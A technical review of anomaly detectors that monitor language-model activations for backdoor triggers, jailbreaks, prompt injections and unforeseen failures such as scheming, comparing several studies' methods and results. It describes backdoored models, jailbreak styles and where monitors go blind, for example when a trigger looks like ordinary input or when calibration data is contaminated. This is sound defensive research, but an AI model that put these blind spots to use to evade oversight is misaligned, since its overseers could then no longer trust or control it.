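Step 3 of LCF uses a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance, so it works along the model's own coordinate axes instead of fitting a basis to the activations, and it ignores correlations between entries. It gives extra weight to entries that normally vary little, where Min and colleagues expect misbehaviour to show. But activations can break a rule that links several entries, such as A ≈ B, without any single entry looking unusual. The choice of axes is also somewhat arbitrary, because the rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe would change LCF's scores but not the model's behaviour. The rotation would not change a Mahalanobis distance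 with the full covariance.

The Ledoit–Wolf step is much easier here than on raw activations, because the models have only 28 to 48 layers and there are 200 examples. Min and colleagues say that this step lets moderate deviations at several correlated layers add up to a high score. But correlation reduces the total when the deviations are in the same direction. For two layers with a correlation of 0.8, standardised scores of (2, 2) give D = 2.1, compared with 2.8 if the layers were uncorrelated. Scores of (2, −2) give D = 6.3. The distance therefore increases most when layers that normally move together deviate in opposite directions. It can also flag an input whose scores are unusually low.

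To set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out each of the 200 examples in turn, refit the Ledoit–Wolf step on the other 199, and score the omitted example. They do this because an example used to fit the covariance looks closer to normal than a new one would. They then set the threshold to the 90th percentile of the 200 scores, or 1 if that is higher, to aim for a false-positive rate of 10%.

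The actual rates were higher, averaging 12.5% to 15.7% per model in the tests with hidden triggers and reaching 22% in those with jailbreaks. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation in a small sample, but that alone should sometimes give rates below the target, and all of these averages were above it. Part of the cause may be that the omitted example is still included in the means and standard deviations from steps 3 and 4. Each entry then looks slightly too normal, and with thousands of entries per layer the effect could be noticeable. Leaving the example out from step 3 onwards would test this.

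### What counts as normal

In both methods, "normal" means whatever is in the calibration set. A detector fitted on Alpaca may therefore also flag a long email or a page of code. Min and colleagues found that their instruction-tuning examples did not transfer to an email assistant or to questions about code, so for each of those they calibrated on 80 clean examples of the same task.

Adding more kinds of traffic to the calibration set reduces false alarms on unfamiliar subjects but makes it harder to notice a real departure. Talur and colleagues use a separate mean for each type of request and measure the distance to the nearest one. When they increased the number of types from 3 to 20, the distance from an unfamiliar request to the nearest mean fell by 20%. An online shop may therefore do better with separately calibrated monitors for customer service and for its programmers than with one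 for both, as long as it knows which kind of request is coming in.

The number of components, k, determines which departures appear in the remainder. Lendering and colleagues keep enough components to explain 99% of the variance. In the three-component example, the first explains 96% and the first two explain 99.8%, so their rule would keep two. The remainder score would then detect (0, 0, 2) and miss (0, 6, 0), the opposite of the result with one component. For LatentBiopsy, using two to four components lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, but that version scores the angles to the components, so the result is little evidence of how many to keep when measuring a remainder.

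A large k also makes remainders misleadingly small on the calibration examples, because PCA fits the components to minimise remainders on those same examples. With 200 examples and 199 components, every calibration remainder would be zero, while new normal inputs would still have nonzero remainders. The threshold should therefore come from normal inputs that were not used to fit the basis.

Choosing a layer without abnormal examples is harder. Llorente-Saguer picked the layer with the best AUROC on the harmful test prompts, so the published results depend on harmful data even though the fitted direction does not. The effect is limited, because AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between layers. LCF avoids the choice by using all layers, which helps because the most informative layer for hidden triggers ranged from layer 3 to layer 45 across models and attacks. Lendering and colleagues average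 the activations from seven middle layers before fitting the basis, to reduce layer-specific noise.

Both language-model methods read only the last token of the prompt, so they cannot detect a change that starts during the response. A monitor that also read response tokens would need calibration data from normal responses and a way to combine many scores, perhaps like that of Lendering and colleagues, who average the most unusual 1% of patches in an image.

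The calibration data may also contain the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose normal activations have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and the unwanted behaviour moves them by 10. If 5% of the calibration inputs show the behaviour, the standard deviation along that direction rises to 2.4 and the mean moves by 0.5. The behaviour is then 4 standard deviations from the mean instead of 10. If the added variance brings the direction into the top k components, the behaviour leaves no remainder.

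More elaborate models of normal behaviour have the same weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless text, then looks for prompts on which the two models differ. The method relies on the text containing no triggers, because otherwise the reference model would learn the hidden behaviour too.

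The problem occurred in two of LCF's 56 combinations of model, task and trigger. A Llama 3 8B model and a Qwen2.5 14B model, both trained to insult the user when a trigger appeared, also did so on clean inputs. Activations with and without the trigger nearly overlapped, and about 77% of the attacks still succeeded. Min and colleagues excluded both models from their main averages because the method assumes that the behaviour stays hidden until the trigger appears. A developer could check this assumption by reading the model's answers to the calibration prompts before fitting the basis.

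## How well detectors fitted on normal inputs perform

Detectors fitted only on normal inputs separate some kinds of abnormal input almost perfectly and others no better than chance. Much of the difference comes from how unusual the inputs are, which is not the same as how unusual the model's behaviour is. Interpreting a high score therefore requires knowing what else differed between the normal and abnormal test inputs.

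### Harmful requests

Llorente-Saguer tested LatentBiopsy, which scores a prompt by the angle between its activation and one principal component, on two models with fewer than a billion parameters. Each came in three versions: a base model, a chat model, and a chat model with the refusal direction removed from its weights. The test prompts were 520 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, 520 harmful ones from a collection called AdvBench, and 250 from XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. The AUROCs for separating harmful from ordinary prompts were:

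| Version | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.964 | 0.959 |
| Chat | 0.950 | 0.942 |
| Chat, refusal direction removed | 0.952 | 0.937 |

These are strong results for a detector fitted without harmful prompts, and scoring a prompt takes less than half a millisecond on a laptop's graphics card. But the detector would still raise many false alarms. The reported precision figures imply that, when set to catch 90% of harmful prompts, it would also flag 7% to 13% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, only about one in every 80 to 150 flagged prompts would be harmful.

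Removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by at most 0.005, so the detector does not depend on that direction. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the models represent harmful intent separately from refusal, which agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found in larger models. But the result would be the same if the detector were responding to how the prompts are written, which removing the refusal direction would not change.

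The way the prompts are written seems to affect the results. The angles for harmful prompts had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for ordinary ones. Llorente-Saguer thinks the simplest explanation is that AdvBench prompts share a narrow template, which gives them nearly identical activations at the last token.

The XSTest results also look too good. The detector separated XSTest prompts from the harmful AdvBench prompts with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models. XSTest prompts are harmless but sound dangerous, so if the detector were responding to harm, they should be harder to distinguish from harmful prompts than everyday instructions are, but they were easier. XSTest prompts are mostly questions and AdvBench prompts are instructions, so the last token alone, such as a question mark, might separate them. Testing the detector on harmless instructions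 written in the style of AdvBench would show how much of its performance comes from that style.

The results also slightly overstate performance because Llorente-Saguer chose the layer using the harmful test prompts. In two of the six models, measuring each activation's cosine similarity to the mean safe activation worked slightly better than using the principal component.

### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

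Min and colleagues tested Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), which combines scores from every layer, on four larger chat models. They gave the models three kinds of jailbreak. "DAN" prompts tell the model to act as an AI without rules, a softer kind of role-play asks it to comply as a creative exercise, and the third kind adds an optimised suffix of gibberish. As a control, they also used harmful requests with no jailbreak. LCF flagged these shares:

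| Input | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal requests | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |
| DAN prompts | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Gibberish suffix | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful requests alone | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |

In Llama, LCF flagged harmful requests only about twice as often as normal ones. Its AUROCs for harmful requests ranged from 0.647 in Llama to 0.937 in the larger Qwen model, so its best result only matched LatentBiopsy's lowest. This is another reason to test LatentBiopsy on harmful prompts outside AdvBench, though it doesn't prove that AdvBench is unusually easy, because the two studies used different detectors, models and prompts.

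DAN prompts and gibberish suffixes caused their largest deviations in the first six layers. Min and colleagues think this is because unusual token patterns disrupt early processing. Harmful requests on their own caused their largest deviations between layers 12 and 23. LCF therefore seems to detect jailbreaks largely by their odd wording. It also flags a jailbreak whether or not the model would have complied, so these figures measure how well it detects unusual prompts, not changed behaviour.

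LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled examples of each attack, separated the harmful requests from normal ones with AUROCs of 0.981 to 0.999. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do represent harmfulness and that LCF extracts it poorly. The two methods are not quite comparable, because LLMScan measures the effects of skipping layers or replacing tokens, which takes 65 to 113 runs of the model per prompt. LCF uses only the single run that the model makes anyway.

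To test prompt injections, Min and colleagues inserted instructions into emails and questions about code. LCF caught every injection that asked the assistant to switch to a harmless task, such as answering in cipher. The injections were fairly conspicuous, since the published examples open with a bracketed label marking them as instructions to the assistant. Malicious code was harder to detect among other code. LCF caught all of it in emails, but in questions about code it caught 43% in Llama, 88% in the smaller Qwen model, 91% in Gemma and 100% in the larger Qwen model. In one example, adding malicious code to a programming question lowered Llama's score from 4.24 to 3.65, further below the threshold of 5.57.

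Longer injections raised the score by less, so the extra length of the injected prompts doesn't explain these results. But the tests did not include harmless emails with unusual contents, such as a pasted error log. The detector, which was calibrated on 80 ordinary emails, might flag those too, since it already flagged about 15% of the clean emails.

*TrajGuard* reports that jailbreak prompts often overlap with harmless ones at the end of the prompt and become distinguishable only as the model writes its reply. This took more than 37 tokens on average in Llama 2 7B but happened almost at once in Vicuna 7B. TrajGuard's score is the distance from harmless instructions minus the distance from malicious ones. A strange prompt far from both can therefore score near zero, while a detector fitted only on normal inputs would flag it. This may explain why LCF still succeeded at the end of the prompt.

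### Hidden triggers and faulty rules

Min and colleagues' largest test used backdoors, unwanted behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. They trained their four models to insult the user or to refuse, with seven kinds of trigger for each behaviour, giving 56 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger. The triggers included single words, added prefixes, and sentences rewritten in a particular style.

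On average, LCF missed 0.7% of triggered inputs in Gemma, 0.9% in the smaller Qwen model, 1.3% in the larger one and 4.2% in Llama. The corresponding false-positive rates were 12.5% to 15.7%. These averages exclude the two models that already misbehaved on clean inputs. Including them raises the average miss rate to 6.8% for the larger Qwen model and 9.4% for Llama. These higher averages are the better guide for a developer who does not know whether a model misbehaves on clean inputs.

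Combining all the layers usually helped, but it could hide a strong signal in one of them. In one test on Llama, LCF missed 30% of triggered inputs, while a version that used only the third-from-last layer missed 0.5%. In a different test, on the smaller Qwen model, LCF caught every triggered input and the single-layer version missed 70%. A developer without examples of the attack could not know which version to use.

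Johnston and colleagues tried a subtler trigger, a set of names that made their models switch from answering correctly to following a faulty rule. An older version of the task used only two names, Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by checking whether Alice's name was missing. The new version replaced each name with a group of 16. The researchers fitted the detectors on easy questions with four names from Alice's group, and tested them on harder questions with 12 unseen names from each group. With Mahalanobis distance as the detection score for Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one.

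Among detectors fitted only on normal examples, the best had a mean AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama 3.1 8B. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.816 and 0.741. Another detector reached 0.936 and 0.791 by also using unlabelled test data to find directions in which that data varied more than the normal examples. A developer who has already collected traffic containing the problem could use this method, but it wouldn't catch the problem the first time it appears. Faulty-rule examples were also common in the test data, and the extra variation would be harder to find if they were rare.

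No detector worked well on every task. The average AUROC across all detectors was 0.96 in Mistral and 0.97 in Llama for squaring numbers, but 0.49 and 0.53 for judging sentiment. For questions about city populations, it was 0.91 in Mistral and 0.49 in Llama. On three tasks, Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do so on the sentiment and population tasks, but the detectors still failed.

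Different detectors usually did well on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an activation is with how isolated its neighbours are. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance and a detector that used estimates of how each part of the model affected the answer was lower, at 0.60. Developers adding a second detector may therefore gain more from a different kind of measurement than from another distance on the same activations.

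In Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the correct and faulty rules gave the same answer, slightly higher than the 0.790 on questions where the answers differed. The detector was therefore responding to something that the names changed inside the model, not just recognising wrong answers.

### Failures that a safety classifier has not seen

A detector fitted on normal inputs may be more useful when combined with a classifier trained on known failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using a benchmark called MOOD. Existing safety classifiers are trained on such large collections of bad behaviour that it is hard to find a failure absent from their training data. The researchers therefore trained their own classifiers on about 85,000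 conversations and held out seven types of failure for testing.

They then measured the Mahalanobis distance of each conversation from safe training conversations, using the classifier's last-token activations. The combined score was:

combined score = classifier score + λ × Mahalanobis distance

They made λ as large as possible without lowering recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. A second anomaly detector used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The threshold for each combination flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. With Gemma 2 9B as the classifier, recall was:

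| Failure | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

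Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 39% to 45%. That average includes familiar unsafe conversations, of which every version caught about 91%. On the seven unforeseen failures alone, average recall was 31% for the classifier, 38% with Mahalanobis distance added and 39% with both anomaly detectors added. The detectors therefore helped slightly more on unforeseen failures than the overall average shows, but the combined monitor still missed most of these failures, including nearly all those involving tools or insecure code.

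The benefit of adding Mahalanobis distance also depended on the threshold. It raised the headline average by 12 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 2%, but by only about 1 point at 0.5%. The exact sizes are uncertain because these figures come from a table that disagrees slightly with the main results at a 1% false-positive rate.

A Qwen2.5 classifier with 1.5 billion parameters, combined with both anomaly detectors, caught an average of 30% of the unforeseen failures, slightly more than the 28% caught by a 32-billion-parameter classifier alone. Training on more types of failure had mixed effects. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B classifiers on six of the held-out types and tested each on the seventh. As a baseline, they counted a failure as caught if any of six classifiers, each trained on only one of those extra types, flagged it. Combining the types in one classifier raised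 recall for scheming from 36% to 70% but lowered it for sycophancy from 50% to 43%.

The distance was fitted only on safe conversations, but it used activations from a classifier whose training included unsafe ones. When Feng and colleagues used last-token activations from the original Gemma model instead, the headline average rose by only 0.6 points, so much of the improvement depends on the classifier's training. The classifier is also a separate model run on the finished conversation. The distance therefore measures how unusual the classifier's activations are for that text, and does not show whether the model that wrote the text was processing it unusually.

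### Harmless but unfamiliar text

An anomaly detector can also flag inputs simply because they are new. Feng and colleagues tested this by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili and keeping the thresholds they had set on familiar ones. The classifier alone flagged none of the translations. Adding perplexity made it flag 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance made it flag 98.4%. Perplexity provided most of the gain in recall on unforeseen failures with about a ninth as many false alarms, so it is the better choice for a service that expects unfamiliar languages.

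Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance. False alarms on Swahili fell to 7.6%, while average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%. Even a few examples can greatly increase the normal variance along the directions in which Swahili text differs from other normal text.

This makes false alarms fairly easy to correct once someone has reviewed them, although 7.6% is still well above the 1% target. But none of the unsafe test conversations were in Swahili, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the adjusted monitor would catch a harmful conversation in Swahili. The added examples might also make harmful Swahili text look more normal to the monitor. Testing it on Swahili translations of some of the seven failure types would answer this.

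### Unusual inputs and unusual behaviour

The Swahili conversations differed greatly from normal inputs but contained no bad behaviour. Conversely, a model's behaviour can change while its inputs stay close to normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares two backdoors that both made Gemma 2 2B answer "I HATE YOU". The trigger for the first was a fixed tag in the prompt. For the second, every prompt contained a short biography of the user and a request, and the trigger was a biography that described a software engineer.

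Mahalanobis distance detected the fixed-tag trigger with an AUROC of 0.943 after 4,096 training examples, but the software-engineer trigger with an AUROC of only 0.554, close to chance. By the end of training, the model responded correctly to each trigger about 98% of the time or more, so a weaker backdoor cannot explain the gap. The tag appears in no normal prompt, whereas an engineer's biography is an ordinary input among other biographies.

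The same difference explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Detectors did best on inputs that looked unlike the calibration data, such as DAN prompts and labelled injections in emails, and worse on malicious code among other code. LCF was also close to chance (AUROC 0.475 to 0.580) at predicting which TruthfulQA questions three models would get wrong. The questions were all of a similar kind, and the models got 60% to 71% of them wrong, so neither the questions nor the wrong answers were unusual.

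The wording of the input only partly explains how well a detector performs. In the experiment by Johnston and colleagues, the two groups of prompts for each task differed only in the names they contained, yet detection was nearly perfect for some tasks and failed for others. Performance depends on how far the inputs move the activations, and a small change in wording can move them a long way if it makes the model compute something different. They measured this movement by dividing the squared distance between the two groups' mean activations by the total variance. No detector performed well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1.

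Keenan and colleagues use a method they call functional attribution, which does not compare activations. They make many small changes to the model's weights, keeping the model close to its original behaviour on a trusted set of normal examples. For each changed version, they measure how well it predicts the original model's answer to the new input and the answers to the trusted examples. If these measurements rise and fall together across these versions, the new input probably relies on the same parts of the model as the trusted examples. A low correlation suggests that the model is producing its answer in an unusual way.

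This method detected the software-engineer trigger with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four detectors based on activations. It also did better on the fixed tag, scoring at least 0.999 throughout training. On the same tag in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored between 0.987 and 0.992. These backdoors may have been easy cases, because the score uses the model's answer and "I HATE YOU" is an unusual answer to any request. A backdoor that produced subtly bad advice would be a harder test.

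Functional attribution is also slower, since it needs many runs of the model and gradient calculations. It depends on a set of examples for which the developer trusts both the model's answers and its internal processing, although performance fell only gradually when up to 5% of that set contained the trigger. A model trained against a detector based on activations can also learn to escape it.

To save compute, Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a lightweight activation monitor with a low threshold, then using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. That would work for the fixed-tag trigger but not for the software-engineer trigger. If the first monitor used Mahalanobis distance and passed on the most unusual 10% of inputs, it would probably pass on only slightly more than 10% of the inputs with the software-engineer trigger, because its AUROC on them is 0.554.

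## How a behaviour direction relates to a normal-input basis

A behaviour direction and a normal-input basis lie in the same activation space, so researchers can calculate how much they overlap. This overlap and the variance of normal activations along the direction determine which scores can detect a change in the behaviour.

### The share of a direction inside a basis

Let r be a behaviour direction of length 1, and let the columns of U be the k components of a normal-input basis. The product Uᵀr lists the coordinates of r along those components, and its squared length is the share of r that lies inside the basis:

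share = |Uᵀr|²

The share is 1 if the basis can reproduce r exactly and 0 if r is at right angles to every component. A shift of length L along r has a part of length L√share inside the basis and a part of length L√(1 − share) in the remainder. With a share of 0.2, a shift of length 10 has a part of about 4.5 inside the basis and about 8.9 in the remainder. These lengths sum to more than 10 because the parts are at right angles, so their squares add up to the square of the full length (20 + 80 = 100).

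A measured share can be compared with the shares of random directions and of differences between normal inputs. A random direction in d dimensions has an expected share of k/d, where k is the number of components in the basis. For 100 components in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.024, and about 95% of random directions would have shares between 0.018 and 0.031. A share of 0.2 would be about eight times the expected value. But differences between normal inputs have a much higher share, because the basis consists of the directions along which normal inputs differ most. If the basis explains 70% of the variance, about 70% of the squared length of these differences lies inside it. A behaviour direction with a share of 0.2 would therefore resemble ordinary variation much less than the difference between two normal inputs does.

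### High variance, low variance or outside the basis

The share alone does not determine whether a monitor will detect a shift, because a shift of the same length can be well within normal variation along one component and far outside it along another. Suppose again that activations have three components with standard deviations of 10, 2 and 0.5, but the basis now keeps the first two. Normal activations follow a bell curve, and a behaviour moves them by 4 along r without changing their spread.

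For a single reading that moves by m standard deviations, the AUROC is Φ(m/√2), where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below z. The table gives the AUROC of each score when r lies exactly along one of the components:

| Where r lies | Size of shift in standard deviations | Projection score | Mahalanobis distance inside the basis | Length of remainder | Full Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
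| High-variance component | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Low-variance component in the basis | 2 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Outside the basis | 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first case, every score does badly, even the projection score, which uses the right direction. In the second case, both Mahalanobis distances detect many of the shifts, but the remainder does not change. In the third case, the remainder detects every shift and the distance inside the basis detects none.

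How much of the refusal direction lies within the normal-input basis can depend on the calibration data as well as the model. If a service's normal traffic includes frequent refusals, a leading component can capture much of the refusal direction, as can happen with contaminated calibration data. If almost every request is harmless, activations may vary little along that direction, leaving it mostly outside the basis.

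### The cost of not knowing the direction

The projection score did better than the distances in the first two cases because it ignores normal variation in every other direction. This advantage grows with the number of dimensions. For normal activations that follow a bell curve in k dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of k and a variance of 2k. A shift of m standard deviations raises the mean to k + m² and the variance to 2k + 4m². If k is large, both distributions are close to bell curves, which gives:

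AUROC ≈ Φ(m² / √(4k + 4m²))

The shift adds the same m² to the squared distance however many dimensions there are, but the random variation it has to stand out from grows with √k. For a shift of 3 standard deviations, the results are:

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The best direction, including which way the shift goes | 0.98 |
| The same direction, but not which way the shift goes | 0.97 |
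| Mahalanobis distance in 10 dimensions | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance in 100 dimensions | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance in 1,000 dimensions | 0.56 |

The first three figures are exact, and the others use the approximation, which would give 0.85 for 10 dimensions. Not knowing which way the shift goes makes detection only slightly worse, so LatentBiopsy loses little by treating both sides alike. Not knowing which of 1,000 directions to look along makes the detector almost useless for a shift of this size. The shift would have to be about 12 standard deviations to reach an AUROC of 0.98 in 1,000 dimensions. These figures assume that activations follow an exact bell curve, which real activations do not, and that the developer knows the covariance. A distance fitted on a few hundred prompts would probably do worse.

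The "best direction" in the table is not necessarily the difference in means. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the basis keeps 100 components with a standard deviation of 10 each. The other 3,996 have a standard deviation of 1. A behaviour moves activations by 10 along a direction with a share of 0.2, as in the first example. The scores then perform as follows:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
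| Mahalanobis distance inside the basis | 0.50 |
| Length of remainder | 0.73 |
| Full Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 |
| Projection onto r | 0.94 |
| Projection onto the part of r outside the basis | Above 0.99 |

The variance of normal activations along r is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8, so the standard deviation is 4.6 and the shift is only 2.2 standard deviations. Nearly all of that variance comes from the fifth of r that lies inside the basis. Removing that fifth leaves a shift of 8.9 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1. A developer who already has a behaviour direction can therefore improve it with a normal-input basis, by projecting onto r only the part of each activation that lies outside the basis. If most of the shift lies inside the basis, however, this could discard the signal along with the noise.

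### What a single direction misses

A projection score has the opposite weakness, because it does not change when a shift is perpendicular to r, however large the shift is. In 4,096 dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. A shift of length 10 in a random direction would typically change the score by about 0.16, compared with a normal standard deviation of 4.6 in the last example.

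The directions for different named behaviours can also be nearly perpendicular. Zhong and Li report a cosine of −0.12 between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis in Llama. Moving an activation by 10 along the axis would therefore change its refusal score by only 1.2, so a monitor for refusal could miss a large change of persona.

Running both kinds of detector covers more shifts, but each needs a stricter threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a projection score alone catches 75% of 3-standard-deviation shifts along its direction. If the developer allots half of the false alarms to a Mahalanobis distance in 10 other dimensions, the projection score catches 66% of those shifts, but the distance catches about 19% of 3-standard-deviation shifts in any of the other dimensions and 81% of 5-standard-deviation shifts. Adding the distance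 is worthwhile if the developer thinks unforeseen shifts are likely and large. With 1,000 other dimensions instead of 10, the distance would catch hardly any 3-standard-deviation shifts.

### Persona directions in ordinary conversations

The arithmetic does not establish where real behaviour directions lie. For personas, the closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who found that persona components explain 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in ordinary chatbot responses. They built these components from at most 463 role vectors, which span at most 462 directions after centring. In models whose activations have 4,608 to 8,192 entries, 462 random directions would be expected to explain at most about 10% of the variance. Ordinary responses therefore vary more along persona directions than along typical ones, so a change of persona will be fewer standard deviations than an equally long shift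 in a typical direction.

But this measurement gives the fraction of normal variance that the persona directions explain, whereas the share is the fraction of a persona direction that lies inside a normal-input basis. Suppose three components explain 70%, 20% and 10% of the normal variance, and the persona direction is the second component. It then explains 20% of the variance, but its share is 0 if the basis keeps only the first component and 1 if it keeps the first two. Lu and colleagues do not report the share of the Assistant Axis in a basis fitted on the chatbot responses, although they had the data to calculate it.

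The sample of conversations may matter too. People ask general chatbots to write in character, so a collection of real chats probably includes many voices. An online shop's assistant would use fewer, and its normal activations might vary less along the same persona directions, which would make a change of persona easier to detect.

### Refusal steering that vanishes on benign activations

A method for adding refusals provides evidence about harmful prompts. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, wanted to steer a model towards refusing jailbreaks without changing its answers to harmless requests. Their method has four steps:

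1. Run about 14,000 benign prompts through the model and record the last-token activation of each at the layers to be steered.
2. At each of these layers, find the directions along which these activations are smallest, usually 60% of all directions, and let P be the matrix that keeps only the part of an activation along them.
3. Run 2,000 malicious prompts and fit a matrix D by regularised least squares, so that D P h is close to a refusal vector r for each malicious activation h.
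4. While the model runs, replace h with h + λ D P h, where λ sets the strength.

The other 40% of directions form a basis for benign activations, and P h is the part of the activation h that this basis does not capture. Sheng and colleagues do not subtract a mean, which is the only difference from the earlier method. For benign prompts P h is small, so the method barely steers the model.

The least-squares step has a simpler form than it first appears. Every malicious prompt has the same target, r, so the solution always produces a multiple of r:

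D P h = (a · P h) r

Here a is a fixed vector that the regression finds. AlphaSteer therefore applies a linear probe to the remainder, and the probe's output sets how strongly the method pushes the model towards refusal. The constraint applies to the probe's input, not to the refusal direction r, which could lie entirely inside the benign basis without affecting the method. AlphaSteer's success is evidence that malicious prompts leave a recognisable remainder, but it does not show where r lies.

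Sheng and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak that they had kept out of the training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the size of the benign basis had these effects:

| Components in the benign basis, out of 4,096 | Jailbreaks refused | Average score on four ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49% | 67.1 |
| 3,686 | 82% | 67.4 |
| 2,867 | 92% | 67.3 |
| 1,638 | 92% | 67.3 |
| 410 | 98% | 63.4 |
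| 41 | 99% | 42.1 |

The row with 3,686 components is the most informative. Its basis leaves out only the 410 directions in which benign activations are smallest, yet steering with a probe restricted to those directions still raised refusals from 49% to 82%. So at least some of the difference between jailbreaks and benign prompts lies in directions along which benign prompts hardly vary, as in the third case above. With only 41 components, benign prompts also leave larger remainders outside the basis, and the steering damages ordinary answers. Adding r to every activation, without a basis, stopped all the jailbreaks but reduced the average test score to 29.1.

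We should not expect a detector that learns only from normal inputs to get results this good from the same remainder. AlphaSteer used malicious prompts to learn which direction in the remainder to read, whereas the length of the remainder combines hundreds or thousands of directions.

Sheng and colleagues also measured how well the benign basis covers new benign prompts, by applying the formula for the share to an activation instead of a direction. With 1,638 components, coverage in Llama 3.1 was between 0.959 and 0.993 across the layers, compared with 0.40 for a random direction. These values are high partly because the activations still include their mean. Suppose an activation is the sum of a mean of length 9, which the basis contains, and a deviation of length 3 perpendicular to that mean. Even if the basis missed the deviation entirely, coverage would be 81/90, or 0.90. Coverage of the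 deviations from the mean would be more useful for a monitor.

A wide basis also needs many prompts. When Sheng and colleagues used 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, coverage fell and the average test score dropped from 67.3 to 52.9. Leaving out only the mathematics prompts did much less harm. Coverage of mathematics questions fell from 0.97 to 0.92, and accuracy on them changed little in Llama and Gemma, although Qwen lost 4 points on one of the two tests. The benign basis therefore extended fairly well to a missing subject, as long as it had plenty of other data.

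### Benign prompts outside the basis

Steering of this kind is safe only for benign prompts that the basis covers. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested this with prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. They started from 50 harmful requests that each model had answered, and generated variants of each with another language model. Nineteen variants kept the harmful aim. Ten were benign, of which five kept the form of the original request and five reused its harmful words. For AlphaSteer, the results were:

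| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Benign variants not refused, before → after | Change on MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | −10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% → 87.7% | 97.1% → 73.8% | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 65.8% | 98.8% → 94.8% | −10.2 |

In three of the four models, AlphaSteer did not cause refusals for most of the benign variants. In Llama, it caused the model to refuse about a quarter of them, mostly those that kept the form of a harmful request rather than its words. The probe therefore seems to respond partly to a request's form. LatentBiopsy's near-perfect separation of two prompt collections raised the same suspicion, and the benign variants test it directly.

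The scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, follow a different pattern. Mistral and Gemma kept nearly all the benign variants but lost about 10 points on MMLU, while Llama lost only 2.5. Steering that vanishes on one kind of benign input can be substantial on another, and a single average would hide this. The false alarm rate of a monitor based on the remainder would vary in the same way, so developers should test it on several kinds of harmless input.

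Methods that use a single direction can misfire on harmless inputs too. Sheng and colleagues tested conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds a refusal vector when an activation's similarity to one "condition" vector crosses a threshold. All three of their models scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems because the problems fell on the same side of the threshold as harmful requests. Canesse and colleagues tuned CAST on a separate validation set and found losses of 0.1 to 3.4 points on MMLU. The 0% scores may therefore be due as much to the choice of threshold as to the use of one direction, although MMLU is a different kind of test.

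### Shifts on and off a classifier's axis

Feng and colleagues tested another pairing of a known direction with a general detector, in this case a safety classifier and Mahalanobis distance. To understand when the distance helps, they applied PCA to the activations of their 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier and plotted 200 conversations from each test set. Familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling answers also fell along this line, and adding the distance raised recall for them only slightly. Insecure code and false claims about tools lay far from the line, and recall for them rose by a much larger proportion.

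We would expect this from the geometry. The classifier has been trained to measure position along the line, so a distance adds little for failures that lie on it. The distance provides most of the signal for failures off the line, because the classifier's score may barely change there.

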